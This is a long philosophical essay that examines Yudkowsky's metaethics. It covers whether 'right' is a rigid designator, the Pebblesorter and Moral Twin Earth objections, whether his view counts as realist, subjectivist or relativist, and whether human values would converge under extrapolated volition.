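| Speaker | What the sentence says if "right" is rigid | True? | What it says if "right" varies with the speaker | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
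| Ordinary human | F favours murder | No | My values favour murder | No |
| Human after the pill | F favours murder | No | My values favour murder | Yes |
| Pebblesorter | F favours murder | No | My values favour murder | Only if it leads to more prime heaps |

If "right" varies with the speaker, the pill turns a false sentence into a true one without changing anything about murder or its victims. If the word is rigid, the pill only makes somebody believe a falsehood. Most of us would describe the case the second way, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's account over the simple subjectivism on which "murder is right" means "I approve of murder".

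The middle row assumes that the person who took the pill still speaks our language. That is reasonable on the first day, just as a traveller who has just landed beside a river of XYZ and calls it "water" says something false. It is less clear after a lifetime, or for a community that always had murderous values. Chappell thought that if he had wanted murder all along, he would have been speaking a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" was true. But that wouldn't make murder right, because we use our own word "right" when we describe those people.

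The pill test also applies to ice cream, which seemed earlier to satisfy both of Yudkowsky's claims as well as morality does. In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) restated his theory as the claim that there is no essence of goodness apart from things like truth, happiness and sentient life. When a reader asked how goodness then differs from personal preference, Yudkowsky proposed asking whether it would be right to act differently if my preferences changed. If I came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for me to choose the ice cream with almonds, so my reason for choosing walnuts now is partly that I like them. If I came to enjoy watching trains run over children, it would not be right to leave a child on the track, so my reason for rescuing the child is not that I like rescuing children.

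The two kinds of judgment do differ in this way, which explains why Bensinger's comparison feels slightly insulting to morality. But the difference lies in what we want. We are happy for the choice of ice cream to follow people's tastes, but we don't want the treatment of children to. A Pebblesorter likewise wouldn't want the sizes of heaps to follow anyone's tastes.

### Why he would not say "h-right"

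When Yudkowsky compared humans with Pebblesorters, he wrote "p-right" for whatever leads to prime heaps and kept plain "right" for F. Some readers thought it would be fairer to give both words a prefix and use "h-right" for what is right by human standards, but he refused.

"H-right" could be another name for F, as "the Pebblesorters' favourite numbers" could be a nickname for the primes, or it could mean "whatever humans value". If everyone on Earth took the pill, murder would become h-right in the second sense, although it would still be wrong by F. Yudkowsky thought the "h-" prefix encouraged the second reading and made it look as if being human were the justification. He wrote that he sided with the human view over the Pebblesorters' because it was right, not because it was human.

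Later in August 2008, Yudkowsky compared this mistake to one in mathematical logic. The standard axioms for the whole numbers let a mathematician prove theorems one at a time. A mathematician might also want a general guarantee, proved within the system, that whatever the system proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can already prove P. So a system that proved this guarantee for every P would prove everything, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky thought that "whatever humans value is right" is a guarantee of this kind. A person who reasons that a child will die unless somebody stops the train doesn't need it, and anyone who relied on it would have to accept whatever humans came to value. The parallel is loose, since human beings aren't formal systems, but it explains why he kept insisting on a distinction that many readers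 thought trivial.

Yudkowsky made the argument again without the logic in *By Which It May Be Judged* (December 2012). Three people come across a pie in the woods. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, Zaire wants all of it, and Xannon says that a fair division must give equal weight to everybody's ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky replies that if "fair" meant only "what everyone thinks is fair", there would be nothing for them to have ideas about, just as defining "fzeem" as "what everyone thinks is fzeem" gives the word no meaning.

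A critic noticed in 2008 that the prefix weakens Yudkowsky's rhetoric. "We choose the human view because it is h-right" sounds much less like a reason than "We choose the human view because it is right", even if "h-right" is only a name for F. I think Yudkowsky is correct that "right" doesn't mean "whatever humans value", which gives him good grounds for rejecting the prefix when it implies that meaning, but not when it only makes clear which concept is meant. Somebody comparing two planets might say "Earth water" for the same reason, though nobody on Earth normally needs to.

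By 2012 he also doubted the phrase "rigid designator", which he had accepted in the comments four years earlier. He wrote that he cared about the logical entity, not the word. Someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of triangles has attached the sound to a different subject, which isn't an error. As evidence that rightness is a logical matter, he pointed out that we can't imagine making it good to kill babies by changing some physical object, even a stone tablet with the moral law on it. So the truth about killing babies can't depend on any such object, just as the product of 2 and 3 doesn't depend on the apples we use to illustrate it. This account no longer relies on the theory of language, but we still need to explain why our moral talk is about this logical function rather than one of the many others.

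### Bob and Sally

Chappell found an explanation in Yudkowsky's account, that our desires select the function, but this was also his main reason for rejecting the account. Commenting on the essay of 9 August, he imagined that Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No, it isn't". They seem to contradict each other. But if each of them uses "wrong" to refer to the function their own values select, then Bob has said that abortion is wrong by his function and Sally that it isn't wrong by hers, and both could be correct. Chappell thought any theory of morality had to allow for real disagreement, so he concluded that Yudkowsky had analysed something other than morality.

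A reader called Roko similarly complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person then alive. Yudkowsky replies in other essays that human brains share a design, so Bob's function and Sally's may be the same. In that case they are like two Pebblesorters arguing about 1,957. He wrote that when two people argue about what is right, they are comparing approximations to what each would believe after learning every fact and thinking for a million years. He thought those eventual beliefs might be much closer together than the argument suggests, but admitted that they might not be.

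Other readers tried to help him, with mixed success. One thought the abortion dispute was really a factual one about souls, but withdrew this after following Chappell's link to a better argument against abortion. Another compared Bob and Sally to children who argue over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better because they wrongly suppose there is a fact about it. This explains why Bob and Sally seem to disagree, but it treats morality as a matter of taste, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid. A third proposed replacing Bob and Sally with two AIs, one that maximizes pencils and one that maximizes paperclips, and doubted that the AIs need disagree about any fact.

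*By Which It May Be Judged* gives a fuller account of disagreement. Two people who argue about fairness may have the same function in mind, but one of them has misapplied it, as someone might make a mistake in long division. They may have different beliefs about the situation, such as how many pies there are. Or they may have attached different functions to the word "fair", in which case they want different things and aren't disagreeing about fairness. This account covers most everyday quarrels, but whether it covers enough of them depends on how often people attach different functions to the same word. A reader called Virge asked Yudkowsky what evidence made him so confident that they rarely do.

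Chappell later described two people whose disagreement no information could end. He said that they could still share the concept of what is right and disagree about which acts it applies to. If our concept allows for that, any theory on which their words must refer to different things is wrong. This objection holds even if real people turn out to be too alike to disagree in this way.

Chappell also thought the theory wrongly made us infallible about whether our deepest values are right. If those values determine what "right" refers to, we can be sure they are right without looking at the world. Komponisto replied that we don't know our own values perfectly, so we can be mistaken about what they are. That accounts for many ordinary errors, including the kind people discover when they change their minds about slavery. But Chappell wanted to allow for someone who knows exactly what they value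 most and is wrong to value it. Yudkowsky can say this about a Pebblesorter but not about himself.

### The speed of light

Roko also complained that Yudkowsky was behaving like someone who defines the speed of light as a certain number before measuring it. An international conference did define the speed of light in 1983, as exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, but physicists had already measured it with great precision, and the definition served to fix the length of the metre. Somebody who declared in 1600 that light travels at ten metres per second would have invented a new metre or a new second and learned nothing about light. Similarly, if we want to find out how to live, announcing that "right" means promoting happiness, freedom and so on may only settle how we use a word.

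Roko's comparison doesn't show that Yudkowsky's definition of "right" is arbitrary. Yudkowsky gives a few examples, says that nobody knows the whole function, and expects us to discover more of it by arguing. This is closer to pointing at a beam of light and saying "whatever speed that has" than to announcing a number.

It does show how much depends on what a word refers to. A physicist who measures light can get an answer that has nothing to do with physicists, but Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who investigates F will end up studying what human beings care about and what arguments would move them, because there is nowhere else to look. Roko suspected there was somewhere else, and objected to a definition that ruled it out in advance. Yudkowsky replied that he had once been ready to obey an external morality if he found one, even one that told him to reject happiness, but had come to see that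 he would have no moral reason to do so.

### The same speech with the words swapped

Manon de Gaillande, another reader of the 9 August essay, didn't care about some things most people care about, and had expected an argument that would convince her to adopt common morals fully. She said that Yudkowsky's argument would work for any values. You could tell a paperclip maximizer that "good" means "maximizes paperclips", that it needn't look for a deeper justification, and that it shouldn't give up a universe full of paperclips just because some minds prefer to rescue children. Roko said the same about the Pebblesorters. If you swap "right" and "p-right" throughout Yudkowsky's essay, you get a speech that a Pebblesorter could deliver with equal conviction.

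Yudkowsky agrees that the Pebblesorter could deliver it. He had written half of it himself, and in 2012 he did the same for the paperclip maximizer, which asks whether there is a "clippyflurph" for each action, as we ask whether there is a justification. Preserving life has no clippyflurph, but he says this doesn't make it arbitrary, because lacking a clippyflurph and being arbitrary are different properties.

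He is right that the symmetry doesn't make moral claims false, or no truer than their rivals. Someone could write a speech in praise of prime numbers and turn it into one in praise of even numbers by replacing "prime" with "even". That wouldn't make 8 as prime as 7. The two speeches have the same form but are about different properties, and both can be true.

The critics want a reason to follow F that a Pebblesorter couldn't match with a reason to sort pebbles. Yudkowsky thinks this request makes no sense, because when you ask which function you should use, the word "should" already stands for some function, and if it stands for F, the answer is F. Roko tried to meet the request by looking for values that don't change when we swap the names, and proposed the things an agent has to pursue whatever else it wants. Another reader replied that these things are useless or even harmful for endlessly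 many possible goals. Needing power to make paperclips also doesn't make an agent value power for its own sake.

Nobody has supplied the neutral reason, and it may not exist. Its absence affects how we read Yudkowsky's claim that humans are probably the only creatures for a very long way who are built to do what is right. He called this a moral miracle, though not a causal one. If "right" referred to something selected without reference to us, it would be extraordinary luck that we care about it. On his account it isn't luck, because the word refers to F only because of what we care about. By the same reasoning, the Pebblesorters have a p-miracle of exactly the same size.

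### Moral Twin Earth

The planet with XYZ in its rivers comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who called it Twin Earth. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted it to attack theories on which moral words refer to natural properties in the way "water" refers to H2O. In their version, people on Earth use "right" for acts with one natural property, roughly, having the best consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth are nearly the same as us, but feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. They also have a word spelled "right", which they use to praise, blame and decide what to do, but they apply it to acts with a different property, roughly, conforming to certain duties.

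When the two populations meet and find that their rivers contain different liquids, they conclude that they were using two words spelled alike, and they have nothing left to argue about. Suppose they then discuss whether to kill one innocent person to save five. If "right" works like "water", they should reach the same conclusion and stop arguing. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that they wouldn't. The visitors would say that killing the one is wrong, we might say that it is right, and each side would think the other mistaken. If so, the two words have the same meaning although they track different properties, so the meaning of "right" can't be the property it tracks.

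They were attacking other philosophers, but the argument applies directly to Yudkowsky, who has to say that the two populations are talking past each other. In a later story, Yudkowsky describes aliens called Babyeaters, who eat most of their children and think it moral, and he says that translating their word as "morality" is an error. One of his readers asked why we shouldn't then say that Spanish "ética" doesn't mean ethics. Suppose Spaniards care somewhat more about family duty than we do, and less about freedom. We could declare that ethics is about freedom and that Spaniards are really discussing something called "familydutyhonoring". This is plainly absurd, and it would be just as absurd to say that the people who wanted to abolish slavery and the people who didn't were discussing different things.

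Yudkowsky can answer that many of the same arguments move both us and Spaniards, and that we would probably converge if we heard them all, so both words refer to one function that each of us knows imperfectly. The Babyeaters wouldn't converge with us. Convergence is a principled test of whether two words refer to the same thing, and it gives a sensible result for Spaniards. It doesn't help with Moral Twin Earth, because Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the difference is permanent.

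Another answer is that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. Roko asked Yudkowsky how telling humans and Pebblesorters that they were discussing different subjects would stop them from fighting over the galaxy. Yudkowsky replied that the fighting didn't show they were discussing the same subject. Natural selection has shaped us for ends we often reject, but we don't disagree with it about what is good. Somebody countered that a fox and a rabbit seem to disagree about where the rabbit should be. Yet neither has a false belief about this, even though only one of them will get its way. Perhaps the two Earths are like this, and when the people on each say "you are wrong", they mean that they will not go along.

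That is a plausible account of what happens between humans and Pebblesorters. Few people have the intuition that a Pebblesorter who calls a heap of 13 correct has contradicted something we believe. The account is less plausible for the visitors from Moral Twin Earth, who give reasons and feel guilt, and who might ask us to look again at the person we are about to kill. We would translate their word as "right" because of how they use it, long before anyone had worked out which function it referred to. If that is how we decide what a moral word means, then there is a stronger case for translating the Pebblesorters' word as "right" than Yudkowsky allows, because they also use it to settle every question about how to live.

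## Decide between the labels realist, subjectivist and relativist

Philosophers assign these labels by asking a few questions about moral claims. Five of them are enough to place Yudkowsky:

1. Can moral claims be true or false at all?
2. Are some of them true?
3. Would the true ones stay true if people's attitudes changed?
4. Does a moral sentence keep its truth value whoever says it?
5. Do moral claims bind every rational agent, whatever it wants?

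The table shows which label fits each set of answers. A dash means the question no longer arises, and "either" means the label fits whichever answer a person gives. F is still the function that Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to.

| View | True or false? | Some true? | Survive a change of attitudes? | Same whoever speaks? | Bind every rational agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | No | – | – | – | – |
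| Error theory | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Subjectivism about the speaker | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Subjectivism about all humanity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relativism | Yes | Yes | Either | No | No |
| Realism, loose definition | Yes | Yes | Either | Either | Either |
| Realism, strict definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Kant's view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's view | Yes | Yes | Yes, once F is fixed | Yes, if people share F | No |

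The labels overlap. Someone who thinks "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing" is a subjectivist, a relativist and, in the loose sense, a realist, so three readers can label this view differently while agreeing about its content.

Yudkowsky thinks that "murder is wrong" is true, so he is neither a non-cognitivist nor an error theorist. He isn't a Kantian, because he thinks a paperclip maximizer has no reason to care what is right. He told one commenter that we can apply the standard of goodness to every intelligent being, but that they won't all apply it to themselves. Nearly all the arguments about his label are about whether moral truth depends on attitudes or on who is speaking.

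### Prime numbers and a spaceship

In the comments on the August essay, a reader quoted a definition of relativism to Yudkowsky. Under it, words such as "good" and "wrong" have no universal truth conditions, and how they apply depends only on social convention or personal preference. Yudkowsky denied being a relativist in that sense too.

A reader called Nominull defended Yudkowsky against the charge of relativism. Yudkowsky admits that a creature might care about prime numbers and not about morality. Nominull argued that if this makes Yudkowsky a moral relativist, he must also be a "primality relativist", since he admits that humans care about morality and not about prime numbers. Yudkowsky thanked Nominull and was glad that somebody had understood.

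Scott Alexander replied that by this standard nobody could be a relativist about anything. He imagined a spaceship that left Earth five years ago by Earth's clocks and one year ago by its own. According to Einstein, each clock is correct in its own frame of reference. But we could define "time" as time on Earth, where most people live. A crew member who said that one year had passed would then be mistaken, because what had passed was one "s-year". Time would no longer be relative, but only because we had redefined the word.

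Nominull and Alexander are each right about their own example. Whether 7 is prime doesn't depend on an observer, but the time since the launch does, because nothing in the laws of nature makes Earth's clocks more correct than the ship's, and redefining words doesn't change that. Which example morality resembles depends on whether humans and Pebblesorters are measuring one thing from two positions or studying two subjects. Moral Twin Earth raised the same question. Writing "p-right" for the Pebblesorters' word doesn't answer it, just as writing "s-year" doesn't answer the crew.

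Yudkowsky's view also keeps much of the substance of relativism under another name. A relativist thinks that no standard is privileged, and Yudkowsky offers no neutral reason for preferring the human standard to the Pebblesorters'. If "relativism" means only that no neutral judge favours one standard, it is fair to call Yudkowsky a relativist.

One reader who replied to Alexander guessed that Yudkowsky would accept that Japanese is easy for Japanese people, but not that eating children is right for the Babyeaters, and wondered why the two cases differ. Another took Yudkowsky to be claiming that morality is special in this way, and had never seen evidence that it is.

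A defender answered that morality doesn't have to be special, and that "right" is the English word for a concept that includes human flourishing and excludes murder, just as "prime" includes 7 and excludes 8. "Right" could work this way, but only if its meaning is complete without reference to a particular person. The relativist thinks "right" is like "easy to speak", which always means easy for someone.

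A reader of a much later discussion made a milder version of Alexander's complaint. The reader had noticed that they and their friends used the word "blonde" for different people. Whether somebody is blonde is an objective fact in the reader's language and in the friends' language, so one could deny that blondeness is relative. But people rarely think of two neighbours as speaking languages that differ in a single word, so saying that "blonde" has no objective definition describes the situation better to most listeners. The reader thought the same was true of "good", and that Yudkowsky rejected the relativist label because of a correct quibble about words.

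Komponisto gave the most exact statement of what a relativist might recognise in the theory, in the discussion that ChrisHallquist began. It uses the idea of extrapolated volition, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Komponisto distinguished two claims:

- morality for humans = the extrapolated volition of humans
- for any group X, morality for X = the extrapolated volition of X

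Komponisto thought that Yudkowsky argued for the claim about humans and only implied the general one. The general claim doesn't specify a group, so a relativist could accept it. Yudkowsky wouldn't, because he doesn't think Pebblesorters have a morality of their own.

Others appealed to popular usage. One reader told Yudkowsky that ordinary people who hear of "moral facts" imagine facts that every agent must obey, and that they call anyone who denies this a relativist. That may be so, but most academic realists would then be relativists too, because they don't think that moral facts can motivate every mind.

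### Whose attitudes, and how much they vary

A user called Jack made the clearest case for "subjectivist" in 2013, when he told buybuydandavis that a view can be both subjectivist and universalist. On his definitions, morality is subjective rather than objective if moral statements are really about what goes on in somebody's mind, and relative rather than universal if it varies. That allows four possible combinations.

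| | Universal | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The same moral facts for everyone, whatever anyone thinks | Morality is whatever the local law says |
| Subjective | Morality depends on attitudes that all people share | Morality depends on each person's own attitudes |

Jack's example about the law is slightly awkward, because laws depend on the minds of the legislators who make them, but it shows how a standard could vary between countries without depending on the opinions of the person applying it.

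Jack classified Yudkowsky's view as subjective and universal. On his reading, moral judgments concern the attitudes people would have if they were perfectly rational and fully informed, and these attitudes might be much the same for all humans. He noted that other philosophers had held this view before Yudkowsky. He also admitted that whenever he tried to describe Yudkowsky's view, he seemed to read his own into it.

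TheAncientGeek objected to Jack's terms. For TheAncientGeek, subjectivism means that the truth of a moral claim depends on the individual who makes it, so a subjective morality can't be universal, and people who use "subjective" to mean "mental" are misusing the word. Jack answered that a fact can depend on minds without depending on the mind of the person stating it. The price of a diamond is one such fact, since someone who finds diamonds ugly is still wrong if they say the price is zero.

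Jack's usage is more helpful here because it lets us ask about attitudes and speakers separately. But his classification overlooks the pill. If moral claims were about what people would want on reflection, changing those wants would change which claims were true, and Yudkowsky denies this. So in the table, humanity-wide subjectivism gets a "no" under attitudes and Yudkowsky's view gets a "yes".

A subjectivist can reply that this "yes" is too easy to get, because we could get it for anything. Suppose "delicious" refers rigidly to whatever produces the tastes I actually enjoy today. Chocolate would then still be delicious if everyone came to hate it, so "chocolate is delicious" would pass the test about attitudes. But we would say that our tastes had picked out a property and that we had decided to keep calling it by the same name, not that the deliciousness of chocolate is as independent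 of us as the carbon in a diamond.

The question about attitudes is two questions. The first is whether murder would become right if people wanted it. Yudkowsky answers no, and here he sounds like a strict realist. The second is why "right" refers to F and not to one of the endless other functions. He can only answer by pointing to what human beings care about, which makes him sound like a subjectivist. Chemists who explain why "water" refers to H2O also have to mention people, since people chose which liquid to name. But chemists can then describe what sets H2O apart from other liquids without mentioning people, whereas it is hard to say what sets F apart from other functions except that it is the one we care about.

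### What Yudkowsky calls himself

Yudkowsky's labels for his view have varied. In the 2008 essays he denied being a relativist and mostly avoided the word "realist". Readers who later tried to classify his view reported that he had accepted both "realist" and "cognitivist anti-realist". His fullest attempt to relate his view to those of other philosophers is Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, written some years after the essays.

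In the theory's example of extrapolation, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, and you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. A person's values can change in the same way when they learn more facts, consider more arguments, or understand themselves better. On this theory, what is right is the output of a function that the actual person would reach by going further in those directions.

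Arbital says that the theory rescues moral realism, in the sense that "there is a fact of the matter out there" about how right something is. But "realist" isn't on the list of standard terms it then applies to the theory. The list describes the theory as cognitivist, naturalist, externalist about motivation, and reductionist. Naturalist means that the theory doesn't need moral properties beyond those that science and logic deal with. It is reductionist because a powerful enough computer could in principle work out what is right.

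The argument for realism relies on an analogy with counting. Suppose you could ask a superintelligence how many grains of sand your brain would believe were on a beach if it had all the evidence and plenty of time. The answer would tell you how many grains there were, but your belief wouldn't determine the number, and a pill that made you miscount wouldn't change it. Likewise, if a trustworthy AI told you that after long reflection you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether eating them is right, but your preference wouldn't make it right or wrong.

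This does show that an idealized mind's verdict can be evidence for a fact without creating the fact. But we can check a count of sand in other ways. We could weigh the beach, or ask someone with a completely different brain to count it, and if your idealized brain gave another number, we would conclude that something was wrong with your brain. Arbital identifies rightness with the result of extrapolating the person you now are, so no independent check could show that result to be mistaken. One commenter there drew the subjectivist conclusion and went further. They said that values always belong to somebody, and that a pill that made you value killing would change what is right for you.

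*Extrapolated volition* at least explains why Yudkowsky rejects a stronger realism. Some philosophers think that rightness is a property that can't be reduced to anything else. He compares this to a tag attached to good acts, and asks how our brains could detect such tags and why we should care about them if they did. If somebody swapped the tags so that murder carried the good one, we would still think murder wrong.

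In 2025 or later, readers disagreed about the labels on the Arbital page. One wrote that calling Yudkowsky a moral realist was deeply misleading, because most philosophers would identify his theory as a form of subjectivism. Another cited the page and argued that the theory was "straightforwardly" realist, because it allows moral claims to be true and moral beliefs to be mistaken. This reader added that it resembled the moral functionalism of the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, and that everybody counts Jackson as a realist. The first reader, who knew the page well, replied that Yudkowsky uses philosophical terms in his own way, so nobody should take his labels at face value. In this reader's view, the theory might amount to a minimal realism, but not a robust one.

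A third participant called the view group-level relativism, because under it only the extrapolated values of human beings make a moral claim true or false. A fourth had tried to read all the essays to find out what Yudkowsky thought about morality, but gave up and still didn't know.

Contrary to the reader who argued for realism, a subjectivist can also allow for mistaken moral beliefs, since people often misjudge what they would want if they were better informed. The two main opponents disagreed about how much a theory must include to count as realism, but they didn't give different answers to any of the five questions. The Arbital page gives each of them some support. Besides Jackson, it names as forerunners the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, on which, roughly, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would recommend. Railton called his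 own view moral realism, but other philosophers class such theories as subjectivist because they base value on what somebody would want.

Reference works don't settle the choice of label either. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defined realism loosely in *Essays on Moral Realism* (1988), adding that it requires "Nothing more", and so counted some forms of subjectivism as realism. Stephen Finlay's 2007 survey of the field gives a more demanding definition, on which moral claims have to describe moral facts, such as obligations or goodness, that make them true. Subjectivism is usually distinguished from relativism, but a table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists moral subjectivism as a kind of relativism, next to cultural relativism. Someone who looks up Yudkowsky's view could therefore label it realist, subjectivist or relativist, depending on which work they consult.

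He is a realist by Sayre-McCord's definition. He is a realist on the strict definition only if we accept that fixing a word's reference makes a fact independent of our attitudes. That seems too generous, because fixing the reference of "tasty" would then make it an attitude-independent fact that chocolate is tasty. "Subjectivist" is more informative if it means that human attitudes explain why this standard rather than another is the moral one, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that we could make cruelty right by approving of it.

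### Whether people share one target

Whether he is also a relativist depends partly on whether "right" refers to the same function when different people say it. A commenter on the August essay pointed out that moral philosophers who ask for a universal standard normally mean one that covers all possible humans, not all conceivable minds. If so, the Pebblesorters don't affect whether he counts as a relativist.

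Yudkowsky's statements leave it unclear whether everyone shares one moral function. In August 2008 he agreed with a reader who described moral judgment as an attempt to solve a problem defined by the mental machinery that the speaker and listener share, which suggests one function for all of us. Arbital, however, says that "right" stands for a constant fixed "for each person at a single moment in time". An exasperated reader asked him whether everyone was running the same abstract computation or each person had their own, and these might happen to coincide.

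His reason for optimism is what he calls the psychological unity of humankind, an idea he took from evolutionary psychology. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together. Suppose that some piece of mental machinery needs six, and that each is present in a tenth of the population, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is

0.1⁶ = 1/1,000,000

so natural selection would have almost nobody in whom to favour the complete machine. Selection can build such a thing only one step at a time, by making each gene nearly universal before the next one is of much use. We should therefore expect all healthy people to have the same complex machinery, including whatever we use to feel sympathy or judge that something is unfair. People differ mainly in simpler ways, as they differ in height.

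The argument is good, but it is about people's mental machinery, not the conclusions they reach with it. For example, every healthy child has the machinery for learning a language, yet children grow up speaking thousands of different ones. Kaj Sotala, another writer on LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky that human minds are more diverse than the argument implies.

Simple differences can matter too. Imagine two people who agree on all the facts and care about exactly the same two things, happiness and freedom. They rate an act by giving happiness a weight w and freedom the remaining weight:

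score = w × happiness + (1 − w) × freedom

One policy would produce 10 units of happiness and 4 of freedom, and another would produce 5 and 8.

| Weight on happiness | Happier policy | Freer policy | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | Happier |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | Freer |

The two people have the same psychological makeup and give the two considerations nearly the same weights, but they want different policies. Each would be correct about their own function. They would agree about almost everything else, since neither would choose a policy that was worse on both counts. Further arguments might bring their weights together, but the psychological unity of humankind doesn't guarantee it.

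Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't worry much about moral systems that differ in the third decimal place. The reader with the unusual use of "blonde" thought those were the interesting differences. This reader considered it deeply blameworthy to get angry, while some of the reader's friends considered it blameworthy not to get angry at outrageous things. As far as the reader could tell, neither view rested on any further reason. Another example was the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one whose lives are excellent. The reader thought that Robin Hanson found this attractive and that Yudkowsky found it unacceptable, and didn't expect more information to make them agree.

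Someone replied that everyone understands both sides of the quarrel about anger. We praise people who stay calm as "gracious" and "open-minded", and people who get angry when they should as "courageous" and "loyal". On this view, the friends share all their intuitions but differ in how much they rely on each. The same person noted that parents everywhere use baby talk and that audiences on the other side of the world still watch *Macbeth*. These are fair examples of how much people have in common. But two people who give the same intuitions different weights can still disagree about a lot, as the arithmetic shows.

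The reader also argued that people do sometimes change each other's deepest values, but often through novels and films rather than reasoning. The outcome depends on what talented artists happen to believe, so even if this process made everyone agree, that wouldn't be evidence that everyone had been aiming at the same thing all along.

A commenter on *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics* writes V(Humans) for the human standard and V(Pebblesorters) for the Pebblesorters' standard, which is primality. The commenter says that if one human, Alice, turns out to have a standard that differs from V(Humans), this doesn't make morality subjective. That is reasonable if Alice has a brain injury, just as we don't give up on human eyesight because some people are blind. It is less reasonable if a third of humanity differs from the rest in the same way as Alice. Another commenter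 there complained that the whole account was unfalsifiable, and it would be if we could count every dissenter as an exception.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was familiar with the academic literature, thought the gap was in the essays themselves. In ChrisHallquist's discussion, Muehlhauser granted that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical world. But Yudkowsky also seemed to say that it is true. That would require human values to converge strongly as people learned more and removed contradictions from their beliefs, and Muehlhauser couldn't find an argument that they would.

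Philosophers have had the same dispute. Michael Smith, the internalist who wrote about Jones and the clinic, held that moral claims are true only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires on moral matters. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's account of reasons but thinks this condition fails, because we arrive at a person's rational desires by correcting their present ones, and people's present desires differ too much for the corrections to give everyone the same desires. If rational desires diverge, Smith's view implies that there are no moral truths at all. Divergence would be less serious for Yudkowsky's theory, since each person's claims could still be true of that person's function.

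Recent writing on the long-term future is mostly pessimistic about convergence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects two reasons for hope, that people already agree about a good deal of morality and that morality has improved over time, and argues that we shouldn't expect convergence even under reasonably good conditions. Convergence here means that most people come to hold the correct moral view and are also motivated to promote what is good. Yudkowsky's view requires much less, because two people can be talking about the same function even if neither ever works out what it outputs, as the Pebblesorters were for most of their history.

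*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* (2026) comes closer to his question. It defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by that position's own standards. Some disagreements will disappear before anyone reaches an endpoint, because one side's position fails in practice. The essay's example is the Chinese government advising the Cuban government to introduce markets. Others disappear because positions have to be coherent. The ancient Confucian Xunzi thought human nature was bad, and on the essay's reading he argued that if people were naturally good, they wouldn't need the rites that Confucians use to improve them. You can believe that people are bad and need the rites, or that they are good and don't, but the other combinations are hard to hold. A commenter replied that Xunzi's case was mostly empirical.

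That still leaves two coherent positions. If a superintelligent Confucian and a superintelligent Taoist each examined themselves and the world and decided to stay as they were, there would be at least two endpoints. According to the essay, finding only one would be surprising, "since I suspect there are no universally compelling arguments". But Yudkowsky's claim is about all possible minds, and *No Universally Compelling Arguments* leaves open that some arguments would move every healthy human, so the claim can't show that humans will end up in different places. The essay's other reason is better. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering could coherently conclude that there should be no life anywhere, while someone who thinks the joys of life outweigh its sorrows could coherently want a universe full of it. Both positions have human defenders, and it isn't obvious what either side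 has failed to understand.

Another 2026 essay is titled *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want after such reflection. If "right" refers to my own extrapolated values when I say it, I can't consistently call those values bad, but I can call yours bad, and you can say the same of mine. If this happens often, the theory implies most of what relativists claim.

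One critic raised the worse possibility that a typical person's values might not become coherent however far we extrapolated them. Then "right" would have no function to refer to, even for a single speaker, and Yudkowsky's answers to the first two questions would also be in doubt. The critic thought "right" should still mean something in such a world.

Neither full agreement nor complete incoherence seems very likely. People's functions may well agree on whether to torture children for fun but differ on population size or the ethics of anger. Yudkowsky's theory would then make "torturing children is wrong" true whoever says it, while "anger is wrong" may be true when one friend says it and false when another does. The label "relativist" would therefore fit him on only some moral questions.

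## Tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement

Someone who calls Yudkowsky a relativist may have misread him, or may have understood his argument but use a different word for its conclusion. Someone who thinks his two claims conflict may also be confused, or may have a good objection. A better explanation will help only the readers who are confused. Yudkowsky and his critics argued for years over which side was confused.

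### Each side thought the other had missed the point

Roko, the critic who brought up the speed of light, later wrote a post about the theory, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010). It describes a view on which nearly all beings, whether human, alien or AI, would agree about what state the universe ought to be in, and would help bring it about, if they had enough computing power and knew enough science. Roko thought that most philosophers who call themselves realists don't believe anything that strong, and that Yudkowsky didn't either. On Roko's account, Yudkowsky has a long list of criteria for goodness and calls it the true one, but an alien with a different list wouldn't change its own after learning where ours came from.

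Yudkowsky replied that Roko had understood perhaps three quarters of his points, but said one was "genuinely completely lost" on Roko and several others. He thought they had failed to understand it, rather than understood and rejected it. Roko answered that Yudkowsky seemed to mean that, on his theory, eating babies still wouldn't be right even if somebody altered every human to like it, and asked whether there was anything else to get.

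Komponisto told Yudkowsky of having "the same feeling, from the other direction". Komponisto accepted that "right" is a rigid designator and that changing humans wouldn't change what is right. But Yudkowsky could have called many other functions "right", and Komponisto thought Yudkowsky had chosen his function by looking at human brains and liking what he found there.

So neither critic had made the simplest mistake of thinking that the theory would make murder right if people wanted it. The remaining disagreement seems to have been about justification. Yudkowsky would say that we should save a baby because children should live and be happy, not because saving babies is the human thing to do. Komponisto had heard this answer and wanted one that didn't already rely on human values. Repeating the point about rigid designators couldn't settle this disagreement.

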